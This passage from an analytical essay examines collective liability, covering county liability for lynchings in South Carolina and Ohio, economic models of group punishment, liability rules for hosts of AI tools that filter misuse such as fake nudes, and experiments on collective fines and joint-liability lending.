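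Later laws against lynching are easier to study because researchers have counted the killings. A lynching is a murder by a group that claims to be carrying out justice, and in the United States the victims were mostly Black. The leading figure at South Carolina's 1895 constitutional convention was Ben Tillman, a former governor and declared white supremacist who wanted to take the vote away from as many Black men as he could. The few Black delegates proposed measures against lynching, and Tillman supported the idea because he thought lynching discredited white rule.

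The convention made any county where a lynching took place pay the victim's family at least $2,000, whether or not its officials had done anything wrong. Tillman had asked for $5,000. A Columbia newspaper argued, much as Mansfield had, that a heavy enough tax would give every man an interest in keeping the peace. A Charleston newspaper predicted that there would be no more lynching.

Wertheimer's *Race and the Law in South Carolina* estimates that the state had 57 lynchings in the ten years before the provision and 60 in the ten years after it, including possible and probable cases. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if each lynching were an independent event, the counts would be compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about half. The true uncertainty is wider because mobs sometimes killed several people at once. One attack in Barnwell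 County in 1889 accounts for eight of the deaths in the earlier period.

The number of lynchings also changed a great deal for other reasons, before counties were liable for them. In his first year as governor, Tillman told sheriffs to prevent lynchings and called out the militia where necessary. Contemporaries counted only one lynching in 1891, down from an average of four or five a year over the previous decade. In 1892 he told a campaign crowd that he would lead a mob to lynch a Black man who raped a white woman. The following year lynchings reached their highest level since the 1870s.

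Counties also faced little risk of paying in the first ten years of the rule, because juries would not find against their own county when families sued.

| Victim, county and year of death | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Brown, Orangeburg, 1897 | His father asked for $10,000. The judge ruled for the county, the state supreme court ordered a new trial, and two juries then found for the county |
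| Elbert Harris, Anderson, 1898 | His mother asked for $10,000. Two juries found for the county, and judges rejected both verdicts |
| Marion Cantey, Clarendon, 1913 | His father asked for the $2,000 minimum, and a jury awarded damages in 1914 |
| W. T. Sims, York, 1917 | Two juries found for the county. At a third trial, the judge ordered it to pay his widow $2,000 |
| Willie Earle, Greenville, 1947 | His mother asked for $5,000, and the state supreme court upheld her claim against the county in 1949 |

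At the end of 1904, a newspaper reported that no family had yet won a case. The comparison of 57 lynchings with 60 therefore tests a threat that counties had little reason to take seriously. It is still evidence against what newspapers said at the time. One called the provision a dead failure in court but said that it had largely succeeded in suppressing lynching.

Jurors had a financial interest in the verdict because they lived in the county that would have to raise the money. Of the men on Clarendon County's 1902 jury list, 70 per cent owned property, and only one of the 161 researchers could identify was not white. Racial loyalty may well have mattered more to them than tax, since juries also acquitted lynchers in criminal trials, where the county had nothing to pay. Either way, a law that makes a group pay will have little effect if the group also decides whether it owes anything.

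Families usually won after 1914, and by the mid-1920s judges routinely ordered counties to pay $2,000. Lynching also declined over these decades. But Wertheimer suggests that juries began siding with families because white people increasingly disapproved of lynching, and that the successful claims then strengthened this trend. The change in opinion would have reduced lynching even without payments, so the law alone cannot explain the decline. Each taxpayer's share was also small, since $2,000 split equally among 4,000 people is fifty cents each.

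The charge sometimes fell on the wrong county. In February 1947 a group of taxi drivers from Greenville went to the jail in neighbouring Pickens County, where the jailer handed over Willie Earle without a struggle. They killed Earle just after crossing back into Greenville County. Greenville County argued that Pickens should pay, because charging the county that gave up the prisoner would do more to deter lynchings. The court charged Greenville County, where the killing took place. The drivers came from Greenville, but the Pickens jailer had the best chance to save Earle, and taxpayers in his county paid nothing for his decision.

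Some of the people who had to pay tried to change the law. Opponents in South Carolina tried to repeal the provision at least three times in its early years, and soon after the Cantey verdict a state senator from Clarendon proposed abolishing county liability. These attempts failed, and the rule is still in the state code, in *South Carolina § 15-51-210*, which allows a county to recover its money from the lynchers.

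Ohio passed a similar law in 1896, after mobs lynched two Black men and nearly lynched others in 1894. Harry C. Smith, a Black newspaper owner and legislator, and the civil rights campaigner Albion Tourgée pushed for it. A victim's representatives could claim up to $10,000. They could file in an adjoining county, which was meant to protect them from intimidation but could also give them jurors who would not have to help pay the award. The Ohio Revised Code section *Damages in case of lynching* still allows a survivor to recover up to $500, or $5,000 for an injury that permanently prevents manual work.

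The law did not stop a mob in Urbana from lynching Charles Mitchell in broad daylight in 1897. *Black Lynching in the Promised Land* (Howard 2013) reports that the lynching cost Champaign County taxpayers $10,000, half of which went to Mitchell's heirs. Howard thinks Smith and Tourgée were naive to expect an enraged mob to consider its tax bill. Leading citizens also encouraged or joined at least two of the lynchings, although Smith and Tourgée had assumed that the mobs consisted of disreputable people whom community leaders would restrain. Wealthy onlookers in Bristol had likewise failed to restrain the rioters.

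Howard's longer thesis, *Black Lynching in the Promised Land* (2017), examines twelve lynchings in Ohio between 1876 and 1916. Nine took place in the twenty years before the law and three in the twenty years after it. Legislators acted soon after an exceptionally violent year, so a quieter period might have followed anyway. Howard concludes that it is impossible to say with any certainty whether the law was responsible for the decline.

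If the law made officials braver, some people whom mobs would have killed would have narrowly escaped instead, so failed attempts are useful evidence. Ohio had at least four such escapes after 1896, but it had three in 1894 alone, when counties did not yet have to pay. Howard suggests that court rulings against counties may have influenced local officials, but quotes no official who gave the tax as a reason. A better test would count every mob that formed, successful or not, and compare Ohio with neighbouring states that had no such law over the same years. Neither the Ohio cases nor the South Carolina totals do this.

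In 1916 Sheriff Sherman Eley of Lima got a Black prisoner, Charles Daniels, out of town before a mob could reach him. When Eley came back, the mob nearly lynched him instead. Eley risked his life, though his own share of any damages would probably have been a few dollars at most.

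## What economic theory predicts when a group or a single host must pay

Sheriff Eley had very little of his own money at stake, and economic models of shared liability predict that most people in that position will do nothing. The models predict that the people who might still act are those who can help very easily and those who owe a large part of the bill. A firm that has to pay for the misuse of its AI tool owes the whole bill, so it has a strong reason to act. The danger is that it will refuse too many lawful uses.

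### Punishing a group to reach one of its members

Some models of group punishment assume the enforcer knows that a member of a group did the harm but not which one. Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, compares punishing everyone in the group with investigating and then punishing one suspect. Let B be the value to society of punishing the offender, k the loss to society from punishing an innocent person, and n the number of people in the group. Punishing everyone is worth B − (n − 1)k. Punishing one suspect is worth pB − (1 − p)k − c, where p is the chance the suspect is guilty and c is the cost of the investigation.

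Suppose that a group has ten members, that punishing the offender is worth £1,000 (B), and that a £300 investigation identifies the right person nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise. If the harm from punishing each innocent person (k) is valued at £20, punishing everyone is worth £820 and investigating is worth £598. If k is £50, investigating is slightly better, at £595 against £550. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much society minds hurting innocent people. Miceli thinks that group punishment declined because people became less willing to punish the innocent and because governments became better at finding offenders.

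In *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, Dillbary and Miceli let the enforcer choose how many people to punish, as well as the size of the penalty and how hard to look for the culprit. In their example, one of 200 protesters does $500 of damage. The enforcer could fine all 200 people $500 each, or pick people at random and fine 50 of them $2,000 each or one of them $100,000. The culprit loses $500 on average under each plan, so all three deter him equally, and the enforcer need not spend anything on finding him. In general, the number of people fined times the fine must equal the size of the group times the harm.

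The $100,000 fine works only if every protester can pay it. If each can pay at most $2,000, the enforcer has to fine at least fifty people, so fining a group makes up for the culprit's lack of money. If nobody can pay more than $400, even fining everyone deters too little. Dillbary and Miceli do not recommend group punishment. When their model includes the harm to innocent people, the best policy is either to punish one person or to impose the largest possible penalty on each member of a group.

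The hundred's liability does not fit this model well. In the model, punishing the whole group, including innocent people, ensures that the guilty person pays. This works only if he belongs to the group, and a rioter from the next hundred paid nothing. Section 6 also collected only the value of the damage, however many residents shared it. If 2,000 residents split a £10,000 bill equally, a rioter among them would owe £5. To deter him as the model describes, the law would have to charge every resident £10,000, or £20 million in all.

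Dillbary and Miceli similarly argue that a fixed sum deters less as more people share it, but their historical evidence is weak. They quote a history of frankpledge, the system of mutual guarantees within a tithing. In the passage, the incentive is weak because the fine on the tithing, a heavy burden in the twelfth century, had since lost much of its value, rather than because more people shared it. The passage presents the hundred's liability as Edward I's attempt to strengthen that incentive.

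If the charge on the hundred prevented riots, then, it must have done so mainly by influencing innocent residents.

### When neighbours' knowledge justifies charging them

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued that collective liability suited early societies because people had almost no privacy. As *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* summarises his argument, the threat of making the whole group pay led members to report what they knew about one another and gave them a reason to control anyone who was likely to cause harm and too poor to pay for it.

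The economist Hal Varian applied similar reasoning to the Grameen Bank, which lends to villagers in small groups whose members guarantee each other's loans. The villagers can judge better than the bank who will repay, and they choose their own partners, so they can leave out a neighbour who gambles. Residents of a hundred, by contrast, had to guarantee whoever lived there. An AI host is more like the borrowers, since it can turn a customer away.

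Miceli adds this kind of knowledge to his model. If q is the chance that the group will hand over the offender, punishing the group is worth B − (1 − q)(n − 1)k. In the example with k at £50, if the group hands over the offender half the time, the value of group punishment rises from £550 to £775, compared with £595 from investigating. Charging neighbours is therefore easiest to justify when they know things that would cost the authorities a lot to find out.

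Group members must also be willing to use what they know. Miceli expects large groups to do badly because an offender can hide in them and each member leaves the searching to others. Members of small groups may be too loyal to give anyone up. He suggests that group punishment would work best with groups of moderate size that do not last long enough to form strong loyalties. A hundred was large and permanent, both of which are disadvantages on his account.

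A court can use liability to draw out information, as in the California case *Ybarra v Spangard*. A patient was injured during an operation, and the staff would not testify against one another. The court let him collect from several of them, although he could not show which one was responsible. The legal scholar Saul Levmore asked why the court did not go further. If the harm is $500 and each person will owe $600 unless the culprit is found, even the culprit saves $100 by confessing. The threat may fail if the culprit doubts that a court would take $600 from each innocent nurse. The 1585 robbery law made a milder form of the same threat, since it freed a hundred from liability if it caught one robber.

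### Why each resident waits for the others

*The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari Mattiacci, 2003) models a clan whose members share their wealth equally and pay together for crimes against other clans. Each member decides how much crime to commit and how much effort to put into the clan's security, which includes watching relatives. If the clan has N members, each bears the full cost of his effort but receives only 1/N of what it saves. He also gets the full benefit of his crimes while paying only 1/N of the compensation.

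A clan member adds effort until the burden of the last unit equals w′/N times the value he places on a little more consumption, where w′ is what that unit adds to the clan's wealth and N is the number of members. As N grows, effort falls and crime rises. Suppose an evening on watch saves the clan £30, and a man values the sleep he loses at £3. He keeps watch in a clan of six, where his share of the saving is £5, but not in a clan of sixty, where it is 50p. Greater wealth has a similar effect, because an extra pound matters less to a rich man while his sleep is worth just as much to him.

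Parisi and Dari Mattiacci offer this as one reason societies gave up communal liability as groups grew larger and richer. They note that the liable group usually stayed small, limited to relatives who shared an ancestor three or four generations back. They do not test the explanation against data, and better courts could have produced the same change. The explanation also fits England poorly, since local districts called hundreds remained liable for 600 years although they were far larger than any such family. Perhaps lawmakers kept the rule because it compensated victims, regardless of its effect on residents' incentives.

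The same logic applies to a riot. Suppose a crowd is about to do £10,000 of damage and 2,000 residents would share the cost equally, at £5 each. A hundred men could prevent the damage by turning out, which would cost each of them £20 in lost wages, danger and trouble. Prevention would cost £2,000 and save £10,000, so the residents together would gain £8,000.

However, a man who turns out spends £20 to save himself £5. He loses £15 even if ninety-nine others have come and his arrival prevents the riot. If fewer have come, or if a hundred are already there, his arrival makes no difference and he loses the full £20. Every resident therefore does better by staying at home, and they all pay £5 for a riot that they could have prevented by sharing a cost of £1 each.

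If one landowner bears a quarter of the rate, or £2,500, he can pay all hundred men their £20, a total of £2,000, and still gain £500. The other residents save about £3.75 each without doing anything. Anyone who bears more than a fifth of the rate has a reason to do the same. The clan chiefs whom Parisi and Dari Mattiacci describe were in a similar position, because they stood to lose most from claims against the clan.

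The landowner also has to be fairly sure that the riot is coming. If he must hire the men in advance and the chance of a riot is one in two, he spends £2,000 to save an average of £1,250. He gains only if the chance is above 80 per cent, whereas the residents together gain if it is above 20 per cent. Between those figures, protection is worth buying for the residents together, but none of them will buy it alone. A compulsory rate could pay for the watchmen, if the ratepayers would agree to one.

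Before 1585, robbery victims could sue a rich resident for the whole sum, which put rich residents in much the same position. A resident who thought there was a one in four chance of having to pay £10,000 faced an expected loss of £2,500, the same as the landowner in the example.

Free-riding matters less if the useful act costs little. Suppose an innkeeper overhears where the crowd will meet, and a note to a magistrate would cost him £1 in trouble and prevent the riot. Sending it saves him £5, unless he thinks someone else will. A shared charge should therefore produce warnings more readily than guards, and experiments could test this prediction. If the rioters might burn down the inn of anyone who informs on them, the note costs far more than £1 and the innkeeper will probably keep quiet.

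### Misusers who cannot pay, and gatekeepers

A single firm that must pay for all the misuse of its tool is like a landowner who pays the entire rate, because neither can wait for other payers to act. But charging the firm still needs a justification, because the misuser did the harm.

Economists usually prefer to charge the person who can prevent harm most cheaply. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that a malicious user can avoid uploading a fake sex video at no cost, while a platform has to pay for staff or software to find it. But the user may not expect to pay for the harm. Suppose a fake does £5,000 of harm, its maker owns only £500, and victims identify one such man in ten. He can expect to lose £50 on average, so he will go ahead if making the fake is worth £60 to him. Raising the damages to £50,000 would not deter him, because he would still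 have only £500 to lose. Prison might, but only if he expects to be caught.

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct if they were not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have been able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He uses "gatekeeper" to mean someone who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company cannot easily publish audited accounts if no auditor will sign them.

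A rioter didn't need help from local householders, so residents were gatekeepers only in a loose sense. Someone who wants to make a fake nude does need a tool, but another tool may work just as well. If half the people an operator turns away get their picture elsewhere, its filter prevents only half the harm you would estimate from its records.

### When a platform should pay

Spier and Van Loo argue that economics does not support the broad immunity that American law gives online platforms. Platforms often earn money from the people who cause harm. A fraudulent advertiser pays fees, and a shocking fake draws viewers who see other advertisers' ads. A platform may therefore have little financial reason to remove such people unless the law gives it one.

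The need for liability depends heavily on who is harmed. A platform that harms its customers may lose them. On this basis, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had argued that makers of widely sold products often have enough reason to make them safe without liability. Spier and Van Loo accept that this can hold where buyers are well informed, but doubt that most platform users understand the risks. The argument fails altogether when the victim is a bystander. A woman whose colleague turns her photograph into a fake nude may never have used the app, so its maker would not lose her as a customer.

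The main example is Pornhub, a pornography site that carried videos from a producer called GirlsDoPorn. GirlsDoPorn had lied to young women about where it would publish the videos. It moved money offshore and declared bankruptcy when the women sued, so it was largely judgment-proof. The women were not Pornhub's customers. GirlsDoPorn's channel had drawn over 600 million views, and Pornhub knew of an earlier lawsuit in which the producer's employees had admitted lying. Some of the people responsible received long prison sentences, but the prospect of prison had not stopped them.

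Spier and Van Loo would also ask whether the platform could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. They think automated screening has made this far easier than it was in the 1990s. They also weigh the cost of lawsuits against the benefits, because in American injury claims, victims typically receive less than half of what defendants spend. If each harm is small, liability may cost more than it saves.

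One proposal would keep the misuser liable and make the platform pay whatever he cannot. Misusers with money would still have some reason to hold back, and the platform would still have a reason to stop those without it.

### A filter that blocks too much

Suppose people use an AI tool 1,000,000 times a month, and 100 of these uses are harmful, each costing its victims £5,000. The host can screen requests with either of two filters, which cost the same to run. Filter A stops 80 per cent of the harm and blocks 2 per cent of good uses. Filter B stops 95 per cent of the harm and blocks 30 per cent of good uses. Each good use is worth £1, of which the host receives 10p and the user keeps 90p.

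| Monthly result, before the cost of running a filter | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | £500,000 | £100,000 | £25,000 |
| Value of blocked good uses | £0 | £20,000 | £300,000 |
| Total loss to society | £500,000 | £120,000 | £325,000 |
| Revenue the host loses | £0 | £2,000 | £30,000 |
| Host's total cost under strict liability | £500,000 | £102,000 | £55,000 |

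With no liability, the host has no financial reason to install a filter. Strict liability gives it a reason to install one, but it chooses filter B when filter A would be better for society. By moving from A to B, the host saves £75,000 in damages and gives up £28,000 in revenue, a gain of about £47,000, while society loses about £205,000. The host ignores most of this loss because it falls on the blocked users, each of whom would have gained 90p.

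The result depends on how common misuse is. With these filters and values, filter B is better for society if the tool has fewer than about 2,700 good uses for each harmful one. Under strict liability, the host prefers B until there are about 26,800 good uses for each harmful one. The tool in the example has about 10,000, so the host chooses B and blocks more than is best for society. If people used an app mainly to make fake nudes, B would be better for both society and the host, so strict liability would not cause this over-blocking.

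The host's choice also depends on how much of the benefit it receives. If it earned more than about 27p from each good use, switching to B would lose it more revenue than it saved in damages, so it would stay with A. Spier and Van Loo point out more generally that platforms need users and so have some reason not to block too much. The host of a free tool that earns a fraction of a penny per use has less reason to avoid overblocking than the host of a paid service.

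Their remedy for over-blocking is to charge the platform for net harm, the harm minus the benefit to users. In their example, a piece of content is worth 15 to users, earns the platform 10 and causes 40 in harm. It should come down, and it does if the platform is charged 40. If the platform earns 30 instead, the total benefit is 45, so the content should stay up, but a charge of 40 still makes the platform remove it. A charge of 25, or 40 minus 15, leads to the right decision in both cases.

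This is hard to apply to a fake nude. A court would have to decide whether viewers' enjoyment counts as a benefit, and the victim would receive less than her loss. In the filter example, the people who benefit are also different from the people who cause the harm. One crude solution is to lower the damages. If the host expected to pay less than about £1,870 per fake, it would prefer A to B. It would also prefer A if courts awarded the full £5,000 but fewer than 37 per cent of victims claimed.

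Spier and Van Loo suggest higher damages when many victims do not sue, so that the platform still takes all the harm into account. In this example, higher damages would bring back the over-blocking. The law could instead charge the host 90p for every good use it blocked. That would turn its £47,000 gain from moving to B into a £205,000 loss, equal to society's loss, and the victims could still receive full damages. In practice nobody could count the wrongly blocked uses reliably, though a right to appeal against a refusal would put some of the cost on the host.

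The problem is more serious in some economic models than in others. *Platform Safety* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that strict liability and negligence (fault-based liability) both lead to efficient precautions if consumers pay for the service. The platforms in that model pay for precautions themselves, whereas users bear most of the burden of filter B. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) introduces a model that Grimmelmann built with the economist Pengfei Zhang. Spier and Van Loo report that both rules can make platforms remove too much in this model.

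### Hosts that close down or cannot pay

Strict liability could also make the host withdraw the tool. With filter A, the host would earn about £98,000 from good uses and owe £100,000 in damages, so it would lose money even before paying for the filter. It can make a profit with filter B. If B did not exist, the host would do better to close the tool, even though the tool was worth about £880,000 a month to society after subtracting the harm.

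The host might raise its price instead. Spier and Van Loo describe a model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier in which gun makers must pay for shootings, which raises the price of guns. If criminals are willing to pay more than hunters, the hunters stop buying first, so criminals become a larger share of the customers. Similarly, a charge of 10p per picture might put off someone who wants to brighten a holiday photo, but not someone who would pay £60 for a fake nude.

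Liability has not always discouraged innovation. Spier and Van Loo cite research on American manufacturers which found that rising liability was associated with more spending on research when liability was low or moderate, but less when it was already high. They also cite a study which found that growing liability between 1967 and 1980 raised the number of small companies by about 20 per cent, which they take as evidence that liability does not favour large firms. The increase may also have occurred because risky work moved into companies too small to pay for the harm they did.

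Strict liability can fail to make a host take precautions if the host is itself too poor to pay the damages. Suppose the host in the example has only £20,000. The damages would exceed that sum with either filter or with none, so a filter would only add to its costs. To influence such a host, the law would have to impose liability on a richer firm that the host depends on, such as an app store, or require the host to hold insurance before operating.

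### If the host pays only when it is at fault

Under fault-based liability, the result depends on which filter the court considers reasonable. If the court chooses filter A, a host that uses it owes nothing and loses only £2,000 in revenue. The host has no reason to pay £30,000 for filter B, and it would owe £500,000 if it used no filter. It therefore uses A, which is the better filter for society, but victims bear the remaining £100,000 of harm.

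A court might easily choose B by mistake, because the victim in the case is a woman whose picture got past filter A, and B would probably have stopped it. The 280,000 extra uses that B blocks every month are not part of her case. If the court requires B, the host installs it and over-blocks just as it would under strict liability.

Uncertainty about the standard can have the same effect. Suppose a host using A would owe the remaining £100,000 if a court decided that A was not enough. It would switch to B if it thought the chance of that decision was above about 28 per cent. A clear standard would therefore prevent some over-blocking, even if it did not change what a court would decide.

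Strict liability does have one advantage for future safety. Suppose an engineer could build a third filter that stopped 95 per cent of the harm and blocked only 2 per cent of good uses. Compared with A, it would save a strictly liable host £75,000 a month. A host that already met the fault standard with A would save nothing, and might even worry that the invention would lead courts to raise the standard.

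Spier and Van Loo think fault-based liability is usually enough for platforms. They would consider strict liability for extreme activities, such as distributing child sexual abuse material, that remain dangerous even when the platform takes reasonable care. They also note that under strict liability courts would not have to judge what a platform should have done, although more victims would sue.

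### Notice rules and the temptation not to look

If a hundred people each make one fake, and the victims complain only after the pictures have circulated, a notice rule costs the host nothing. The host's cheapest choice is then to have no filter, and society loses £500,000 a month.

The rule works much better against people who repeat the offence. Suppose twenty people set out to make five fakes each, each person's first victim complains immediately, and the host then closes the account. Closing the accounts prevents eighty of the hundred fakes, as many as filter A, without blocking any innocent customer. If the complaints take a month to arrive, or the misusers open new accounts, the rule prevents very few.

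Complaints can also be false. If a host earns £1 a month from an account and would lose £5,000 by ignoring a valid complaint, it does better to close the account unless it thinks the chance that the complaint is valid is below one in 5,000. Few hosts could be that sure without an investigation, which would cost more than £1. A notice rule may therefore let a rival or an angry former partner get a lawful user removed.

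A rule that depends on what the host knew also creates another problem, because looking for misuse can increase what the host owes. Suppose filter A gives every request a suspicion score, and ten of the twenty fakes it lets through have fairly high scores. The victims' lawyers could use those scores to argue that the host knew about the ten fakes, and if they succeeded, the host would owe £50,000. Without a filter there would be no scores and the host would owe nothing, so it could save money by switching off a filter that prevents £400,000 of harm a month.

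Miceli describes the same effect inside companies, citing the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen. A company liable for its employees' crimes may not investigate them, because an investigation could uncover crimes that nobody else would have found. Spier and Van Loo criticise early American internet cases in which courts gave great weight to whether an online service had edited its users' posts. A service that did not try to check posts could use that fact in its defence.

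Strict liability gives the host no reason to avoid looking for misuse, since it owes the same amount whether or not it knew. A fault-based rule can also remove the incentive to avoid looking if it covers what the host should have known. Spier and Van Loo would have courts ask what a platform had the technical and financial ability to prevent, whatever it had done in the past. They would consider a notice rule where a platform could not easily find the harm itself. On that approach, a notice rule would suit an operator whose software handles every request much less than a computing supplier that cannot see the pictures made on its machines.

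## Experiments on punishing a group for one member's act

Theory predicts that most members of a large group will leave prevention to others. Historians cannot choose which counties pay for riot damage and compare the results, but experimenters can make similar comparisons on a small scale. They have fined groups of students for one member's selfishness, and a few banks have let researchers decide at random which borrowers must guarantee each other's loans.

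Heckathorn (1988), in *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms*, set out what such experiments might find. When an authority punishes a whole group for one member's offence, the members can make each other comply, revolt against the authority, or do nothing and accept the penalties. In his model, the best choice depends on factors including the group's size and cohesion. A close-knit group is good at acting together, but it may act against the authority instead of the offender. The South Carolina juries that refused to charge their own counties were in effect revolting, while the Bristol householders who stayed at home on the Saturday were passive.

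### Fines on small groups in the laboratory

In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) ran an experiment with 108 students at Columbia University, in groups of three that stayed together for fifteen rounds. In each round, a student received 20 tokens, worth five cents each, and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid half a token to every member, so the group gained when anyone contributed, but a student earned half a token more by keeping a token than by contributing it.

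Each group had a one in three chance of being checked in every round. Under the individual fine, a student who had put in ten tokens or fewer lost seven. Under the collective fine, each of the three members lost seven tokens if any of them had put in too little. In two of the four conditions, students could also punish another member by spending one token to take two from them.

| Condition | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions below the required 11 |
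|---|---|---|
| Individual fine, no punishment by members | 8.2 | 47% |
| Collective fine, no punishment by members | 8.1 | 51% |
| Individual fine, members can punish | 11.4 | 31% |
| Collective fine, members can punish | 10.0 | 36% |

Contributions were two to three tokens higher where members could punish each other, but making the whole group pay did not raise them further. Chapkovski reports that the gap between 11.4 and 10.0 is statistically significant, which would mean that the collective fine reduced contributions. However, his test appears to count every round as a separate observation, although only nineteen groups played in those two conditions. A regression that accounts for repeated choices by the same student puts the overall effect of the collective fine at −0.7 tokens, with a standard error of 1.2. That could easily be chance, so the collective fine may have worked about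 as well as the individual one.

The fines were also weak. Putting in 11 tokens cost a student 5.5 after his own share of the proceeds, while the average fine for putting in nothing was 2.3 tokens a round. A student who cared only about money would have put in nothing and risked the fine. The collective fine also gave students little extra reason to police each other. If a student could get a free-rider to put in 11 tokens, he gained 5.5 from the project under either rule, and the collective fine added at most another 2.3 to that gain.

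Chapkovski expected members to punish each other more under the collective fine than under the individual one, but he reports no direct comparison. He found that students who were caught under the collective fine tended to comply afterwards, at least briefly, whereas those caught under the individual fine contributed less in the next round. Students caught under the collective fine may have felt guilty about costing the others money. Most participants thought the collective fine unfair, and those who thought their rule fairer contributed more.

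Chapkovski also describes an unpublished 2007 experiment by Dickson, in which one member of each five-person group, the enforcer, could punish the others collectively. If the enforcer earned more when the group cooperated, punishment briefly raised cooperation a little. If the enforcer's interests were opposed to the group's, punishment lowered cooperation. This fits Bristol, where many citizens did not want to help the Corporation.

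Another experiment he describes, by Fatas and colleagues (2010), had a better result. If a group's average contribution fell below a target, a randomly chosen member lost his share of the proceeds. Cooperation rose significantly, although participants thought the procedure unfair. A robbery victim before 1585 could likewise collect from whichever resident he chose. But in the game, the chance of exclusion rose with the number of members who gave too little, so each member could reduce his risk by giving more. A householder did not reduce his risk of being sued by staying out of a riot.

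More recent experiments show that collective punishment can deter the offender. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* summarises six studies with more than 11,000 participants in Denmark, the UK and the US. Four were experiments on lying. In these, participants privately thought of a number, saw a random number on the screen, and earned money if they said that the two matched. The experimenters could not tell whether a particular person had lied, but they knew how many matches to expect by chance. If 1,000 people play, and 300 claim a match when only 100 should see one, about 200 have lied. The threat of punishing everyone reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 per cent compared with control conditions, which in this example would leave about 120 liars.

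This does not contradict Chapkovski's result, because he compared a collective fine with an individual one and had no condition without a fine. Schild says that the 40 per cent reduction is similar to what other researchers have found for individual punishment. The lying experiments do not support the idea of mutual policing, though, because participants could not see who was cheating. They must have restrained themselves, either to avoid the penalty or to spare the others. An AI misuser would have no penalty to avoid if only the firm whose tool he used were liable.

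Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, studied groups whose members knew the total contribution exactly but saw only unreliable signals of what each person had contributed. Members could commit in advance to punishing everyone if cooperation fell short of a target, and cooperation was higher than in groups without punishment. The players had a say in whether to adopt the penalty, unlike the hundreds, on which Parliament imposed it.

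*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* describes a game about climate change in which teams of three could sanction other teams as a whole. The teams that contributed least received the most sanctions, but the sanctions did not even out contributions between teams.

### Borrowers who guarantee each other's loans

The Grameen Bank's method is known as joint-liability lending. The stakes are real, and borrowers usually know each other.

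*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes an experiment with the Green Bank of Caraga, which lent small sums to women with businesses on the Philippine island of Leyte. The women met every week at a centre, which had about twenty members divided into groups of five. If one woman failed to pay, the rest of her group owed the money, and if they failed to pay, the whole centre owed it. Between August 2004 and May 2005 the bank ended this liability in 80 of its 169 centres, chosen at random, but kept the weekly meetings. Researchers often saw the women clap when they heard about the change.

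Repayment hardly changed over the next two to three years. On average, 0.2 per cent of a loan was unpaid at its due date, and ending joint liability lowered this by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. The effect is less certain for loans not fully repaid thirty days later, which were about 3 per cent of the total. The article's table shows that their share rose by 1.1 percentage points, but its text says it fell by 1.1, and both give a margin of error of 2.2. If the table is right, the data cannot rule out that such cases doubled.

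Women who joined after the change did not default detectably more often than those who joined centres that still had joint liability. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that joint liability had already kept unreliable women out.

Members watched each other less once they no longer shared the debts. In a November 2005 survey, women who had recently joined a converted centre made errors about 0.26 payments larger when estimating how many payments other members had missed, compared with an average error of 0.65. They were also about six percentage points worse at predicting who would miss a payment. These differences may be partly because women who have to cover a missed payment inevitably hear about it. Members also became less likely to force someone out of a centre, while the bank's officers became more likely to do so.

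Joint liability therefore produced monitoring and punishment, as its supporters expected, but no clear improvement in repayment. The women may have repaid anyway because their neighbours would see them fail to pay at the weekly meeting, or because they wanted another loan. Women with weaker ties to other members were more likely to fall behind after the change than similar women who still had joint liability. This suggests liability may matter more where shame is weak, as it might be among strangers in a large hundred. However, the result was significant for only some of the many measures of social ties that Giné and Karlan tried.

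Joint liability also reduced membership. Centres that dropped it had about three more borrowers on average than those that kept it, and they were less likely to close. A woman who disliked guaranteeing her neighbours' loans could leave the centre, but a householder could escape the hundred's liability only by moving.

*Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 1,148 poor women in 40 Mongolian villages. XacBank offered joint-liability loans in fifteen villages chosen at random, individual loans in another fifteen, and no loans in the remaining ten. Neither type of loan involved weekly repayment meetings, so public shame there could not explain any lack of difference between the two. However, both types required some collateral, which gave borrowers another reason to repay.

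Attanasio and colleagues found no significant difference in default, which they defined as being at least 90 days late, between individual and joint-liability borrowers. But they had only 327 first loans to compare, and their estimate is too imprecise to show that joint liability made no difference. If 5 per cent of individual borrowers defaulted, the estimate would be compatible with a default rate of anywhere from about 1 to 20 per cent among joint-liability borrowers.

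In the same trial, joint liability may have changed how women used the money. Women in the joint-liability villages became more likely to own a business than women in villages without loans, and over time they gave less money to friends. The individual-loan villages saw no such rise in women's business ownership. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that fellow borrowers discouraged women from spending their loans or giving them away.

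Giné and Karlan discuss a lender in India that switched from individual to joint liability and then saw fewer missed payments. The lender also changed the interest rate, the instalment size and the way borrowers paid, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

They also describe a case in which joint liability backfired. A Muslim organisation told Muslims to stop repaying their small loans, and borrowers with several loans tended to default on those they had taken out through groups with more Muslim members. In 80 per cent of the credit groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did. Members who could have repaid their own loans apparently defaulted when they could not cover everyone else's.

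### How far these groups resemble a hundred

Of Chapkovski's four conditions, the one with a collective fine and no punishment by members is most like a hundred under the Riot Act, because the students had to pay for each other but had almost no power over each other. It was still more favourable to collective liability than the Act was, because each student paid the full seven tokens however many others paid, while the residents of a hundred split one bill.

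All these groups were small. The students played in threes, the Philippine borrowers had four immediate partners, and the Mongolian groups had 7 to 15 members. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone acts when hundreds of others could act instead, which was the main difficulty for the residents of a hundred.

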